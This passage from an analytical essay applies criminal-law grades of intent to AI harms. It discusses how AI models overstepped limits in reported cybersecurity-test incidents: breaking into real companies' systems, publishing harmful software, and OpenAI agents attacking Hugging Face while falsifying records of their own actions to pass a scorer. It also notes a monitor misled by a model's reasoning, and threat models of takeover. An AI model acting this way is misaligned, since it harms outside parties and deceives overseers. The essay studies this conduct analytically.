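| Unforeseeable | Extinction follows even though the AI tried its hardest to prevent harm | Blameless accident |

Gao puts the chaff flower under negligence. He describes the last two categories as a spectrum, since consequences can be harder or easier to foresee. He thinks unforeseeable failures would be basically unavoidable even if alignment were perfectly solved, so they mostly fall outside the field of alignment.

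Gao's list omits recklessness. An AI that gives its plan a 5% chance of killing everyone knows there is a risk of extinction, but not that extinction will follow. The list also omits an AI that wants people dead as an end in itself, although that could easily join the intended category. The most important difference from the law is that Gao calls an AI negligent if it could have worked out the consequences, which depends on that AI's abilities, whereas a court asks whether a reasonable person would have been aware of the risk. The trial-and-error dam controller could never have predicted the flood, so its failure falls towards the unforeseeable end of Gao's scale, but a court following the Menlove case would call it negligent.

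Gao connects the categories to the research problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. A solution would reveal consequences the AI foresaw and disregarded, but not ones it never foresaw. It could also give the AI a reason to cause harms it doesn't foresee. If the AI expects people to read its predictions and shut it down when those predictions include extinction, it gains by choosing plans whose deadly effects it cannot predict. Unlike the dam AI, which lost its prediction in training, this AI has its own reason to stay ignorant. An AI that deliberately searched for such plans would at least suspect they were dangerous, so a court could find it reckless or wilfully blind, not merely negligent.

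### What a reasonable AI would have noticed

Applying the outside standard requires choosing whom to compare the AI with. Abbott illustrates how much this choice matters with a human driver going 40 miles an hour on a dry road when a child runs out 150 feet ahead. The car hits the child, but the same model of car driven by software would have stopped in about 100 feet.

A car travelling at 40 miles an hour covers about 59 feet a second and typically needs about 76 feet to brake. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 88 feet first and stops after 164 feet, which is too late. Software that reacts in 0.4 seconds stops the car after about 100 feet. The driver is blameless by the standard of a reasonable person but negligent by the standard of a reasonable computer. A court could still find fault under the human standard if a careful person would have driven more slowly in a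 street with children. At 30 miles an hour, the same driver would have stopped after about 109 feet.

Abbott proposes treating AI systems more leniently at first and people more strictly later. At present, a company that supplies a harmful machine is likely to be liable even if nobody was careless. Under Abbott's proposal, a supplier that could show its system was safer than a reasonable person would be liable only if the system had acted negligently. Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, courts would hold people to the computers' standard too, except those who had no access to one or could not afford it. Courts would compare each AI system with other systems, perhaps the customary, average or safest technology in the industry.

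Rane argues that AI systems should meet at least the standard that applies to humans doing the same work, and ideally a higher one. Rane also argues that researchers should look at the type of mistakes an AI makes as well as the number, because people can anticipate and work around a mistake that a reasonable person might have made. A reasonable person is more careful than the average person, who may occasionally text while driving.

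These standards give different verdicts on the same flood. Suppose a campsite has opened in the valley since the dam AI's map was made. The AI checks the map, which shows an empty valley, and opens the gates, and twelve campers drown. In one version, the only evidence of the campsite is a pattern in thousands of electricity bills in the AI's files. No person could have found it in time, but this AI has found such patterns in similar tests. In the other version, the files contain nothing about the campsite, but everybody who works at the dam drives past the tents. In both versions, a typical control system would check only the map, while the safest one on the market would also phone the local council, which knows about the campsite.

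| The court compares the AI with | Campsite visible only in the bills | Campsite that all the staff pass |
|---|---|---|
| A careful human operator | Accident | Negligence |
| A typical control system | Accident | Accident |
| The safest system on the market | Negligence | Negligence |
| The same AI at its best | Negligence | Accident |

The typical system is a poor standard because a whole industry can be careless, just as most drivers can be. The safest system may be too demanding a standard if it is new, scarce or very expensive, so Abbott makes exceptions in those cases. Judging an AI by its own abilities means that a very capable system is not excused just because a person would have missed the danger too. But used alone, this standard would reward companies for building systems that detect fewer dangers.

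The standard should probably require both the care of a competent human and the best this AI could have done with the time and information it had. Both floods are negligent under that standard. Without the limit on time and information, investigators could run the AI for a month after the flood and call anything it found foreseeable. Rane quotes the U.S. Supreme Court's warning, in a case about police use of force, against judging with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight".

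Ashton points out that jurors can judge what another person should have noticed because they have lived similar lives, but algorithms come in many designs and are not guaranteed to have common sense. Experts would have to explain to a court what it was reasonable to expect from a particular system.

*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes that an algorithm is negligent if it causes injuries more often than all the people and AIs doing the same activity, taken together. Diamantis argues that human behaviour alone is too low a standard for AI, and that many fields have too few algorithms to compare with each other. Suppose human drivers cause 4 injuries per million miles and AI drivers cause 2. If AIs drive 10% of the miles, the combined rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8, so a system that causes 3 injuries per million miles passes. If AIs drive 80% of the miles, the combined rate falls to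 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4, and the same system fails.

This works well for cars, which drive billions of miles. It is much less useful for dams, where deadly floods are rare, and for a catastrophe that could happen only once. A good average is also little help in judging a particular death. A car that rarely crashes but occasionally drives straight at a person in plain view would pass, although no careful driver would make that mistake.

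These calculations do not determine whose injuries count. The builders in Hawaii may not have been negligent by the standards of their time, since few careful builders would have searched the ground for rare plants. If most AI systems came to pay as little attention to people as those builders paid to plants, a court that compared an AI only with other AIs could rule its drowning of a town an accident.

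## How to tell which grade an AI system's conduct falls under

The AI at the dam is easy to grade because the example specifies its goals and predictions. With a real system, investigators have to infer these from what it did, what it wrote and what they can detect inside it. Some lawyers think no such goals or predictions exist.

### Whether there is a state of mind to grade

Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent cannot have criminal intent because it has no mind. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him with a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. English courts can treat a few approving words as enough to make someone an accessory, so Krook thinks a human friend who said the same things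 would probably have been guilty. The law has no way to convict the chatbot. Krook calls such cases a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm that machines cause when nobody has enough control over them to be held responsible.

The gap is wider for offences defined partly by intent. Ashton gives the example of spoofing, which means placing orders on a financial market with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders. Without that intent, placing and cancelling orders is ordinary business. So if an algorithm cannot have intentions, it cannot commit spoofing, even if it has learned to mislead the market.

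Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), agree that today's AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, but think the law can regulate AI without relying on them. They would hold the people and companies who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards. A court could presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose liability without fault. In libel cases, for example, an American public figure has to prove "actual malice", a rule that protects people's freedom to discuss public affairs. A language model has no such freedom to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter it from speaking. Ayres and Balkin would therefore treat a model that invents a scandal as a badly designed product and ask whether its makers took reasonable precautions, such as filters.

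Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), think it hardly matters whether an AI "really" has intentions, because legal intent has never simply meant what is in somebody's head. In 1954, a Virginia court enforced a contract to sell a farm although the seller said he had signed it as a joke, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore ask when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and they would attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind it. They present this as an alternative to Ayres and Balkin, but the two pairs disagree less than this suggests, since both want humans to answer for the harm and Ayres and Balkin count ascribing intentions among the law's ordinary methods.

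The farm case is also a weaker precedent for criminal law than for contract law. The court enforced the sale to protect a buyer who had reasonably relied on it. Punishing somebody for a purpose he only seemed to have would be much harder to defend.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), go further and argue that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as the duties people have, and require developers to design agents that obey them. They are especially worried about governments' use of AI agents, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state, which makes human liability a weak safeguard. Their proposal makes the question of mental states harder to avoid, because an agent cannot obey a rule against knowingly handling stolen goods unless its designers have some account of what it means for the agent to know that goods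 are stolen.

Ayres and Balkin's approach is probably the best one for deciding who should pay, but it leaves out differences that matter for predicting what an AI will do next. By objective standards, an AI that wants a flood and an AI that never thought about one may look equally careless, though only the first will look for another way to release the water. To tell them apart, investigators need only find out whether something in the system functions as goals and predictions. They don't need to settle whether the AI has experiences.

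### What a system needs before the grades apply

Ashton lists ten requirements for ascribing intent to an agent. Some concern the agent's situation. It must partly know the state of the world and be able to choose actions that change that state. Others are tools for whoever is judging the agent, such as a measure of likelihood, a definition of causation and a causal model that people accept as accurate. The agent also needs plans, aims and its own causal model for predicting the results of its actions.

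Some real systems don't meet the requirements for the agent itself. A program in the first stage of learning by trial and error picks actions at random to find out what they do, so it can hardly intend the results. The requirement to have aims is easier to meet, because the agent need only prefer one outcome to others. The controller that learned to turn water levels into gate positions is a borderline case. Ashton thinks such systems plan implicitly, because the rewards for later outcomes shape their earlier choices. But the controller need not predict any particular outcome, so it may have nothing that corresponds to a belief that the town will flood.

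A system can qualify for some grades and not others. It needs an aim to act purposely and a prediction about the particular harm to act knowingly or recklessly, but it can be negligent without either.

Ashton thinks algorithms may be easier to judge than people in one respect, because investigators can look inside them. The judge in a 1980s murder trial told jurors that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and see what he intended, but if an algorithm stores its estimate of each risk as a number, investigators can read it. Large neural networks do not store their estimates in such a readable form, so the people who examine them have to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence, much as jurors do.

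### How well people sort other people

Jurors are not especially good at matching conduct to the legal grades. Creim and Burrow's review found that people tend to confuse neighbouring ones. In the best-known experiments, Francis Shen and colleagues gave ordinary people short stories about someone who causes harm and asked how much punishment he deserved (*Sorting Guilty Minds*, 2011). Even without legal definitions, people regularly distinguished purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct. They did not reliably distinguish knowing from reckless conduct, a distinction that can separate murder from manslaughter in a homicide case.

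A later study suggests there is a real difference between knowledge and recklessness for jurors to find. In 2017 Iris Vilares and colleagues scanned volunteers' brains while they decided whether to carry a suitcase that they either knew contained contraband or knew only might contain it. A machine-learning program could tell the two situations apart from the scans with high accuracy, though its success depended on the size of the risk and on how much the volunteer could learn about it.

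The line between knowledge and recklessness matters most when harm is a side effect, which is how many forecasters expect AI to cause harm. If an AI flooded a town, jurors' impressions of it would probably not be enough to grade its conduct. Investigators need tests that separate what the system was trying to do from what it expected to happen.

### Testing for purpose

Ward and colleagues' test for intention guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then behaves differently. They tried it on a program that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for what it did, although an observer who had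 watched only the training levels would have thought it was. A second program had trained with coins in various places. When it could reach the coin immediately, it no longer headed for the end of the level, so by the same test it intended to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-4. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised taking the aspirin unless he was allergic. The change in advice is evidence that GPT-4 had been trying to get him to seek help.

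In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about yellow fruit until the user said the word, and then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. The researchers then added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys first. Once the user had said "monkey", it went back to bananas, so it had intended "monkey" as a means to "banana".

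A similar test might have been useful with Chail's chatbot. If he had written that he had given up the plan, a chatbot aiming at the Queen's death would have tried to change his mind, while one that simply agreed with its user would have praised the new decision too. Praise would have shown that the killing was not its purpose, but not whether it had recognised the danger.

The researchers' most difficult case also depends on what a model recognised. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it stopped when he no longer needed teaching. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with explosives until the user named one, in which case its fault would be negligence at most. Or it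 may have understood the text all along and given more weight to avoiding harm because the user mentioned the explosive. It would then have known that it was giving somebody the instructions.

The test has practical limits too, because investigators cannot feasibly check every combination of outcomes that might have motivated an agent, and it can be hard to decide whether a changed reply amounts to a changed policy. The test also cannot distinguish knowledge, recklessness and negligence, because the definition deliberately excludes side effects. Investigators need evidence about the system's beliefs to tell those grades apart.

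### Claude in other people's computers

The fullest attempt so far to collect such evidence is the assessment that the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026, after its Claude models broke into real computer systems during four cybersecurity tests. Each was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model searches a practice target for a hidden piece of data. The instructions for each test stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

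Anthropic had already described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time it thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that claim and conceded that it should not have relied only on what Claude said it believed.

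The incidents are a good test of grading by element. Suppose a statute makes it a crime to enter an outsider's computer system without permission. The conduct is entering the system, which all the models did purposely, as a means of finding the flag. The two circumstances are that the system was real and belonged to an outsider, and that the model lacked permission to enter it. The grade for each circumstance depends on how the model interpreted the evidence.

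A mistake about the circumstances can clear someone of a crime. Ashton describes the case of Taaffe, who agreed to bring a package to Britain from Holland. It contained cannabis, but he thought it was currency, which he wrongly believed was illegal to import. The courts acquitted him because he would have committed no crime if the facts had been as he thought. A model that was sure it was attacking a practice target would be in a similar position, except that a court could still ask whether a reasonable agent would have made the mistake.

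Anthropic's investigators used four kinds of evidence to find out what the models believed:

- They read the reasoning that the models wrote between actions, which may leave things out.
- They stopped the record of a test at various points and asked the model questions. The answers changed with the wording.
- They edited the evidence at some point in the record and had the model continue from there, to see whether it acted differently. The edited records could not reproduce the original conditions perfectly.
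- They used tools that translate a network's internal activity into words, but these tools sometimes make things up.

The company trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both are the model's reports about itself, and the incidents show how misleading such reports can be.

#### Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but it found a real one with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account. The model knew that the company was real. Its reasoning mentioned real users, and when investigators asked whether this was a real operating company, it answered yes 89% of the time and was otherwise unsure.

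Its mistake was about permission. When asked whether it was authorized to enter the system, it said yes 75% of the time, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched. Telling it more about how real the company was made no difference, and it kept interacting with the system in about two-thirds of the replays. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut that share from 69% to 23%, and nearly all the remaining interaction was reading pages or data. A firm message from the operator stopped it completely. So it would probably have left the company alone if it had known it had no permission.

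It is less clear whether Opus 4.7 was reckless or negligent about permission. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. Anyone aware of a 25% chance of attacking an uninvolved company is aware of a substantial risk. But in replays of the key moments, Opus 4.7 raised ownership or authority only 1.5% of the time. When the investigators asked who had granted the authority, it conceded every time that it had none, but the investigators' questions may have created the doubt they were meant to detect. If Opus 4.7 could have answered the question but never considered it, it was negligent, like an AI that would have foreseen the flood immediately if an engineer had asked.

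#### The internal research model

Partway through a test, an unreleased research model's practice target shut down on schedule. The model searched for it, reached the internet and spent a long time checking whether the internet was real. It decided that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and that the computers near its old target belonged to other competitors in the test. It broke into some of them and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

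This model took more care than the others but judged the evidence badly. When investigators showed each piece of evidence to a fresh copy of the model, the copy classified 66% of it as pointing to the real internet. During the test, the model had classified only 31% that way. The gap suggests negligence if the standard is what the model could do at its best, or recklessness if it still had some doubt when it attacked.

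The model's decision to stop may deserve less credit than it seems to, because when investigators replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have needed about 120 actions to be more likely than not to stop. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have gone on indefinitely. A court would grade the actual incident, in which the model stopped. The other 94.5% of replays matter more for predicting the next incident, because in them the model carried on even though it could see a real company's name.

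#### Mythos 5

Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably belonging to security firms that check new software, and Mythos 5 used what it gained from one of them to enter a firm's database. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Yet when fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, compared with about 1% in its reasoning during the test.

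That comparison is enough to show negligence, but there is also evidence of recklessness. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that one obstacle "smells like the REAL internet", and that attacking the real library would not be acceptable. It then decided it was probably in a simulation. When investigators interrupted it then and asked how likely it was that the target was real, it said 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Solving an exercise is a poor reason to take even a 5% chance of attacking strangers, so Mythos 5 was probably reckless by its own estimates.

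Ashton cites a pair of hunters who agree that one of them will shoot whatever comes out of the bushes. The shooter is guilty of recklessness at most if he isn't sure whether it is a person, but he is guilty of murder if they have agreed that he should shoot even when he can see that it is. In the replays, Mythos 5 was closer to the first case. When it was about to commit to its plan, stronger hints that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it noted this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often, in about 45% of replays. When a line in the evidence explicitly stated that the target was live on the public internet, it never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

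Soon after Mythos 5 committed to the plan, it acknowledged possible harm to real people in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, more than a thousand actions later, it almost never did. A court that looked only at the moment of publication might find negligence. But publishing was the last step of a plan that Mythos 5 had adopted while it could still see the risk, and the *Model Penal Code* allows a series of acts to count as one piece of conduct. An agent should not get a lower grade because it has talked itself out of a doubt. Mythos 5 had the evidence and explained it away, so wilful blindness doesn't quite describe what it did.

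The internal evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. In 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, one tool for reading its internal activity suggested that it was representing the environment as real. Anthropic doesn't treat this as decisive.

#### The early version of Opus 4.6

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has examined less closely. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the test. It then broke into an outsider's machine that it took to be part of the exercise. Only about 1% of its recorded reasoning raised the possibility that it was attacking somebody unconnected with the exercise, and none of it questioned whether it had permission. Apart from that brief doubt, its fault looks like negligence.

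| Model | Entering the system | That the system was real and an outsider's | That it had no permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Purpose | Knowledge | Negligence, or recklessness if it was aware of its doubts before anybody asked |
| Internal research model | Purpose | Negligence or recklessness, until it recognised a real company and stopped | The same, because it thought the systems belonged to the exercise |
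| Mythos 5 | Purpose | Recklessness | Recklessness, because it relied on the same belief in a simulation |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Purpose | Negligence, apart from a brief doubt | Negligence |

Anthropic uses some of the same words differently. It defines recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm, and finds this in both Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. That definition describes a disposition and doesn't require the model to be aware of the risk at the time. Anthropic also calls Mythos 5's view of its situation negligent because the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real, but a finding of recklessness would already cover that.

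Mythos 5's stated beliefs also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself a Claude model, when Anthropic ran it on the record of the incident. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because it took the talk of a simulation to mean that nobody was at risk. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A grader should therefore judge the actions first and then check whether the stated beliefs explain them.

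Simulated tests are not much help with this element. The company built an artificial version of the exercise and found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run by the newer models, the model had correctly stated that the environment was simulated. A model that behaves badly only when it correctly believes nobody can be hurt has not committed the offence. But a model that reaches that belief too easily is dangerous, and a simulation cannot show how often it would mistake a real environment for a simulated one.

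### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the incident in detail. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecast of deaths from an AI takeover is discussed above.

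The agents entered for instrumental reasons. Many had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Like the Claude models, they entered purposely.

METR describes agents that joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Among the Claude models, by contrast, Opus 4.7 thought that the company it attacked was probably part of the exercise, and Mythos 5 thought, or at least wrote, that its victims were simulated. An agent that recognises that a target is out of bounds has neither excuse, so the grade for the lack of permission is knowledge. The word "simulation" shouldn't decide the grade, because an agent can know that it is taking a test and still know that the test doesn't cover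 what it is doing.

The OpenAI agents also did a lot of research into falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the records it evaluated. Prosecutors often use concealment as evidence that a defendant knew he was doing wrong. Here it is better evidence that the agents knew an automated scorer wouldn't accept their methods, because they wrongly believed it would read the records and disqualify anyone who had found the answer by cheating. It doesn't show what they thought about the harm to Hugging Face. The Claude models didn't try to hide what they had done, but a model that thinks it is in a simulation, or has permission, would have no reason to.

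Giving all 700 agents the same grade would be a mistake. The investigators had more than a thousand very long records and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their illustration of a typical agent's path combines thoughts from three different agents. Some agents may have joined without considering whether they were allowed to. They would be negligent about permission even if other agents knew that joining was not allowed.

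### A separate grade for the developer

The people who build and test an AI also have purposes and beliefs, and a court has to grade those separately. A person's grade can be higher or lower than the AI's. Somebody who tricks a harmless translation program into helping with a fraud acts purposely, while the program may have done nothing wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, many agents probably knew they were acting without permission, but that does not directly show what anyone at OpenAI knew.

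Current law gives another reason to grade the AI and its developer separately. As Ashton explains, a person can usually be an accessory only to a crime that somebody else has committed. Because an AI cannot commit a crime, its developer cannot be its accessory, and prosecutors have to show that the developer's own conduct was at fault. A finding that the AI acted knowingly could still be useful evidence. A company with a reliable test for what its system intended would find it harder to claim ignorance, and one that avoided running the test might be wilfully blind.

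In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal judged a program's trades by what its programmer had known. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led the program to sell at about 250 times the going rate. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake that B2C2, the company behind the program, must have known about. The court found that when the programmer set the price, about nine months earlier, he had not done so to exploit other people's mistakes. It could rely on his knowledge because the program always gave the same output for the same input, so in that sense he had chosen the price.

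Nobody at Anthropic intended Mythos 5 to attack anyone, but its staff purposely ran the models without the safeguards that normally block hacking, which is standard in such tests. They did not know that the models had internet access, because an outside partner had built the environment and configured it wrongly. The company had seen milder versions of the same behaviour in earlier models. Its fault for the harm to outsiders therefore depends mainly on whether a reasonable developer would have checked for internet access before running such models without safeguards. If so, Anthropic was negligent. Otherwise, the harm was an accident on its part. Mythos 5 could be found reckless in either case.

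In a separate incident, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations. Unlike Anthropic's own testers in the other incident, the institute knew the model had internet access. The institute's grade depends on how likely it thought the model was to leave the exercise and whether the value of a realistic test justified the risk. Internet access was standard in the institute's tests at the time, which is some evidence of what testers considered reasonable, though the institute has since ended the practice.

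California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI raises the same questions about the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* reports the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. "Foreseeable" is a term from negligence law. To show recklessness, the state would have to prove that people at OpenAI were aware of the danger and ran the test anyway.

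The evidence published so far doesn't settle whether OpenAI was reckless or negligent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and describes an inquiry into why existing safeguards failed. The safeguards are some evidence that the company took the risk seriously, but they also suggest that somebody had thought of it. METR mentions earlier incidents during training, which were outside the scope of its investigation. If the staff who launched the July test knew about those incidents and saw that something similar could happen, OpenAI may have been reckless. If the reports existed but nobody connected them with the new test, negligence is the better description. The agents' own reasoning can't resolve this, because the distinction depends on what people at OpenAI had read and understood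 before the test began.

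## Whether foreseen and unforeseen harm are separate threat models

People who worry about incidental harm from AI usually have one of two threat models in mind, where a threat model is an account of how a disaster would happen and therefore of what could prevent it. In one, an indifferent superintelligence might know that its factories would make the Earth unlivable and build them anyway. In the other, a capability failure, a system that means no harm might flood a valley because it failed to predict the effects of its actions. Lawyers already divide side effects by what the agent expected, and their grades appear to match these threat models, with knowledge corresponding to the indifferent superintelligence and negligence or accident to the capability failure.

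### The case for the match

In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) argue that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. Sorting disasters by whether they fall on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but do neither. Dividing side effects into foreseen and unforeseen is much more useful, because it seems to show both what would prevent a harm and what would detect it.

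Better prediction reduces harm from capability failures but not from indifference. Suppose an AI controls a dam's gates during 100 storms, and opening them would flood the town in 20 of those storms. An AI that wants to protect the town but recognises the danger only 80% of the time floods it four times on average. If a better forecasting model raises that figure to 99%, the average falls to 0.2. An indifferent AI floods the town 20 times with either model.

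Asking the AI what it expects has the opposite strength and weakness. An honest answer would expose deaths that an indifferent AI predicts but, as Wentworth warned, would not expose deaths that an AI never thought about.

Both arguments assume that an AI that fails to foresee a harm would have avoided it otherwise, and some AIs would not.

### The indifferent agent that never checks

Whether an agent foresees a harm, meaning it is practically certain the harm will occur, is separate from whether it would avoid the harm if it foresaw it. Together, the two questions give four combinations.

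| | Would avoid the harm if it foresaw it | Would cause the harm anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Foresees the harm** | Usually no harm, unless the AI fails to carry out its own decision | An indifferent AI that opens the gates, sure that the town will flood |
| **Does not foresee the harm** | A caring AI that relies on an out-of-date map | An indifferent AI that never looks at the map |

The two AIs in the bottom row cause the same flood, and a court might call both negligent. If engineers gave each of them an accurate map and made it read the map before every release, the caring AI would keep the gates shut. The indifferent AI would still open them and just as many people would drown, but its grade would rise from negligence to knowledge. Overseers might then detect its prediction of the flood, but the town would be safer only if somebody acted on it.

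The caring AI needs better information or a habit of checking, while the indifferent AI needs different goals or operators who can stop it. Some precautions work on both, such as a barrier below the dam or a lock on the gates that only a person can release. Developers who don't know which AI they have should start with those.

Indifference also makes ignorance more likely. An agent that gives no weight to people downstream gains nothing by checking whether anyone lives there, since the answer would not change its decision. Unforeseen harm is therefore poor evidence that an AI would have behaved well with better information. Suppose that 10% of AIs are indifferent and never check, while the other 90% care but overlook the danger in 2% of dangerous storms. Indifferent AIs would cause 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 85%, of the unforeseen floods.

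### Conditional intention and Frank's formula

German lawyers have long argued about how to tell such agents apart, because their law has no grade of recklessness. It recognises only intention and negligence, and punishes negligence only where a statute says so (Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf, 2021, *Developments in German Criminal Law*). The lowest form of intention is *dolus eventualis*, or conditional intention, in which a person seriously thinks that a harm may happen and resigns himself to it. Someone who sees the same possibility but trusts that the harm won't happen is only consciously negligent. Both would be reckless under the *Model Penal Code*.

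*The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* describes the leading case. Robbers strangled a man with a leather belt to break his resistance. They thought he might die and found the prospect extremely unwelcome, but they carried on, and he died. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, held that they had killed him with conditional intention.

Reinhard Frank, who wrote a commentary on the German criminal code, proposed a test for such cases. According to Frister's *Vorsatzdogmatik in Deutschland* ("The Doctrine of Intention in Germany"), the test in Frank's first formula is whether the person would still have acted if he had foreseen the result as certain. The test in his second formula is whether the person was resolved to act however things turned out. An Austrian decision in the legal database JUSLINE applies the second formula. The Free University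 of Berlin's teaching notes, *Abgrenzung dolus eventualis / bewusste Fahrlässigkeit*, describe the person with conditional intention as thinking, "Come what may, I'm doing it," and the consciously negligent person as thinking, "If I had known, I wouldn't have."

Frank's first formula tests for exactly the difference between the two columns of the table. The jurist Lacmann showed its well-known weakness with an invented case. A man at a fairground bets that he can shoot a glass ball out of a girl's hand without hurting her. If he hits her, he plans to drop the rifle and disappear into the crowd. If he had been certain of hitting her, he would not have fired, because he would have lost the bet. Under the formula, he therefore does not intend the injury, although he cares so little about the girl that he has already planned his escape. Frister thinks he does intend it in the traditional legal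 sense, since he has ranked her safety below his interest in the bet.

The same difficulty arose in a real case in Berlin, where two drivers raced along the Kurfürstendamm on the night of 31 January 2016. They ran several red lights and reached a junction at 160 km/h or more, over three times the limit, where one of them hit and killed a driver who had a green light. In 2017 a Berlin court convicted both racers of murder and gave them life sentences, a first in Germany for a street race. Critics objected that anybody who accepted a fatal crash at that speed must also have accepted his own death. Supporters of the verdict compared the race to Russian roulette, since the drivers could not see whether anyone was crossing. After several appeals and retrials, the Federal Court of Justice upheld one driver's conviction and ordered a new trial for the other.

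The racers would presumably have stopped if they had been certain of a crash, but they would have done so even if they cared only about winning and staying alive. Frank's question can test whether the victim mattered to them only if it sets aside everything else they stood to lose. Would they have entered the junction if they were sure to kill a stranger but also sure to win the race unhurt? Would the man at the fairground have fired if he were sure to hit the girl, win the bet and escape?

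Two AI cases need the same correction. The first is a takeover that would be harmless if it succeeded but would start a deadly war if it failed. An AI certain of the war would not attempt the takeover, because it would know it would lose, so its restraint would not show how much it cared about the people killed. The second is an AI that spares people because its operators would otherwise switch it off. It passes Frank's original test under supervision but could still kill once nobody could stop it.

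Frister has a different objection, that courts should punish people for decisions they made and not for decisions they would have made. The jurist Günther Jakobs wanted to treat some people as intending a harm when the danger was obvious, even though they had not noticed the facts that made it likely. He called their condition "fact blindness" and attributed it to indifference. Frister adds that people of ordinary intelligence sometimes miss the obvious for other reasons, such as drink or strong emotion. Both points seem right for criminal courts. The second also supports keeping two boxes in the bottom row of the table, because we cannot infer the cause of ignorance from ignorance alone.

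A forecaster, unlike a court, mainly needs to find out the hypothetical decision, which is also easier to investigate in an AI than in a person. When Anthropic replayed its cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 never continued by its original route once it had explicit evidence that its target was live on the public internet. By Frank's formula, its attack looks more like a failure of judgement than indifference, although it was probably reckless. The replays don't show whether the model stopped to avoid harming people or because attacking a real target was against the rules of the exercise.

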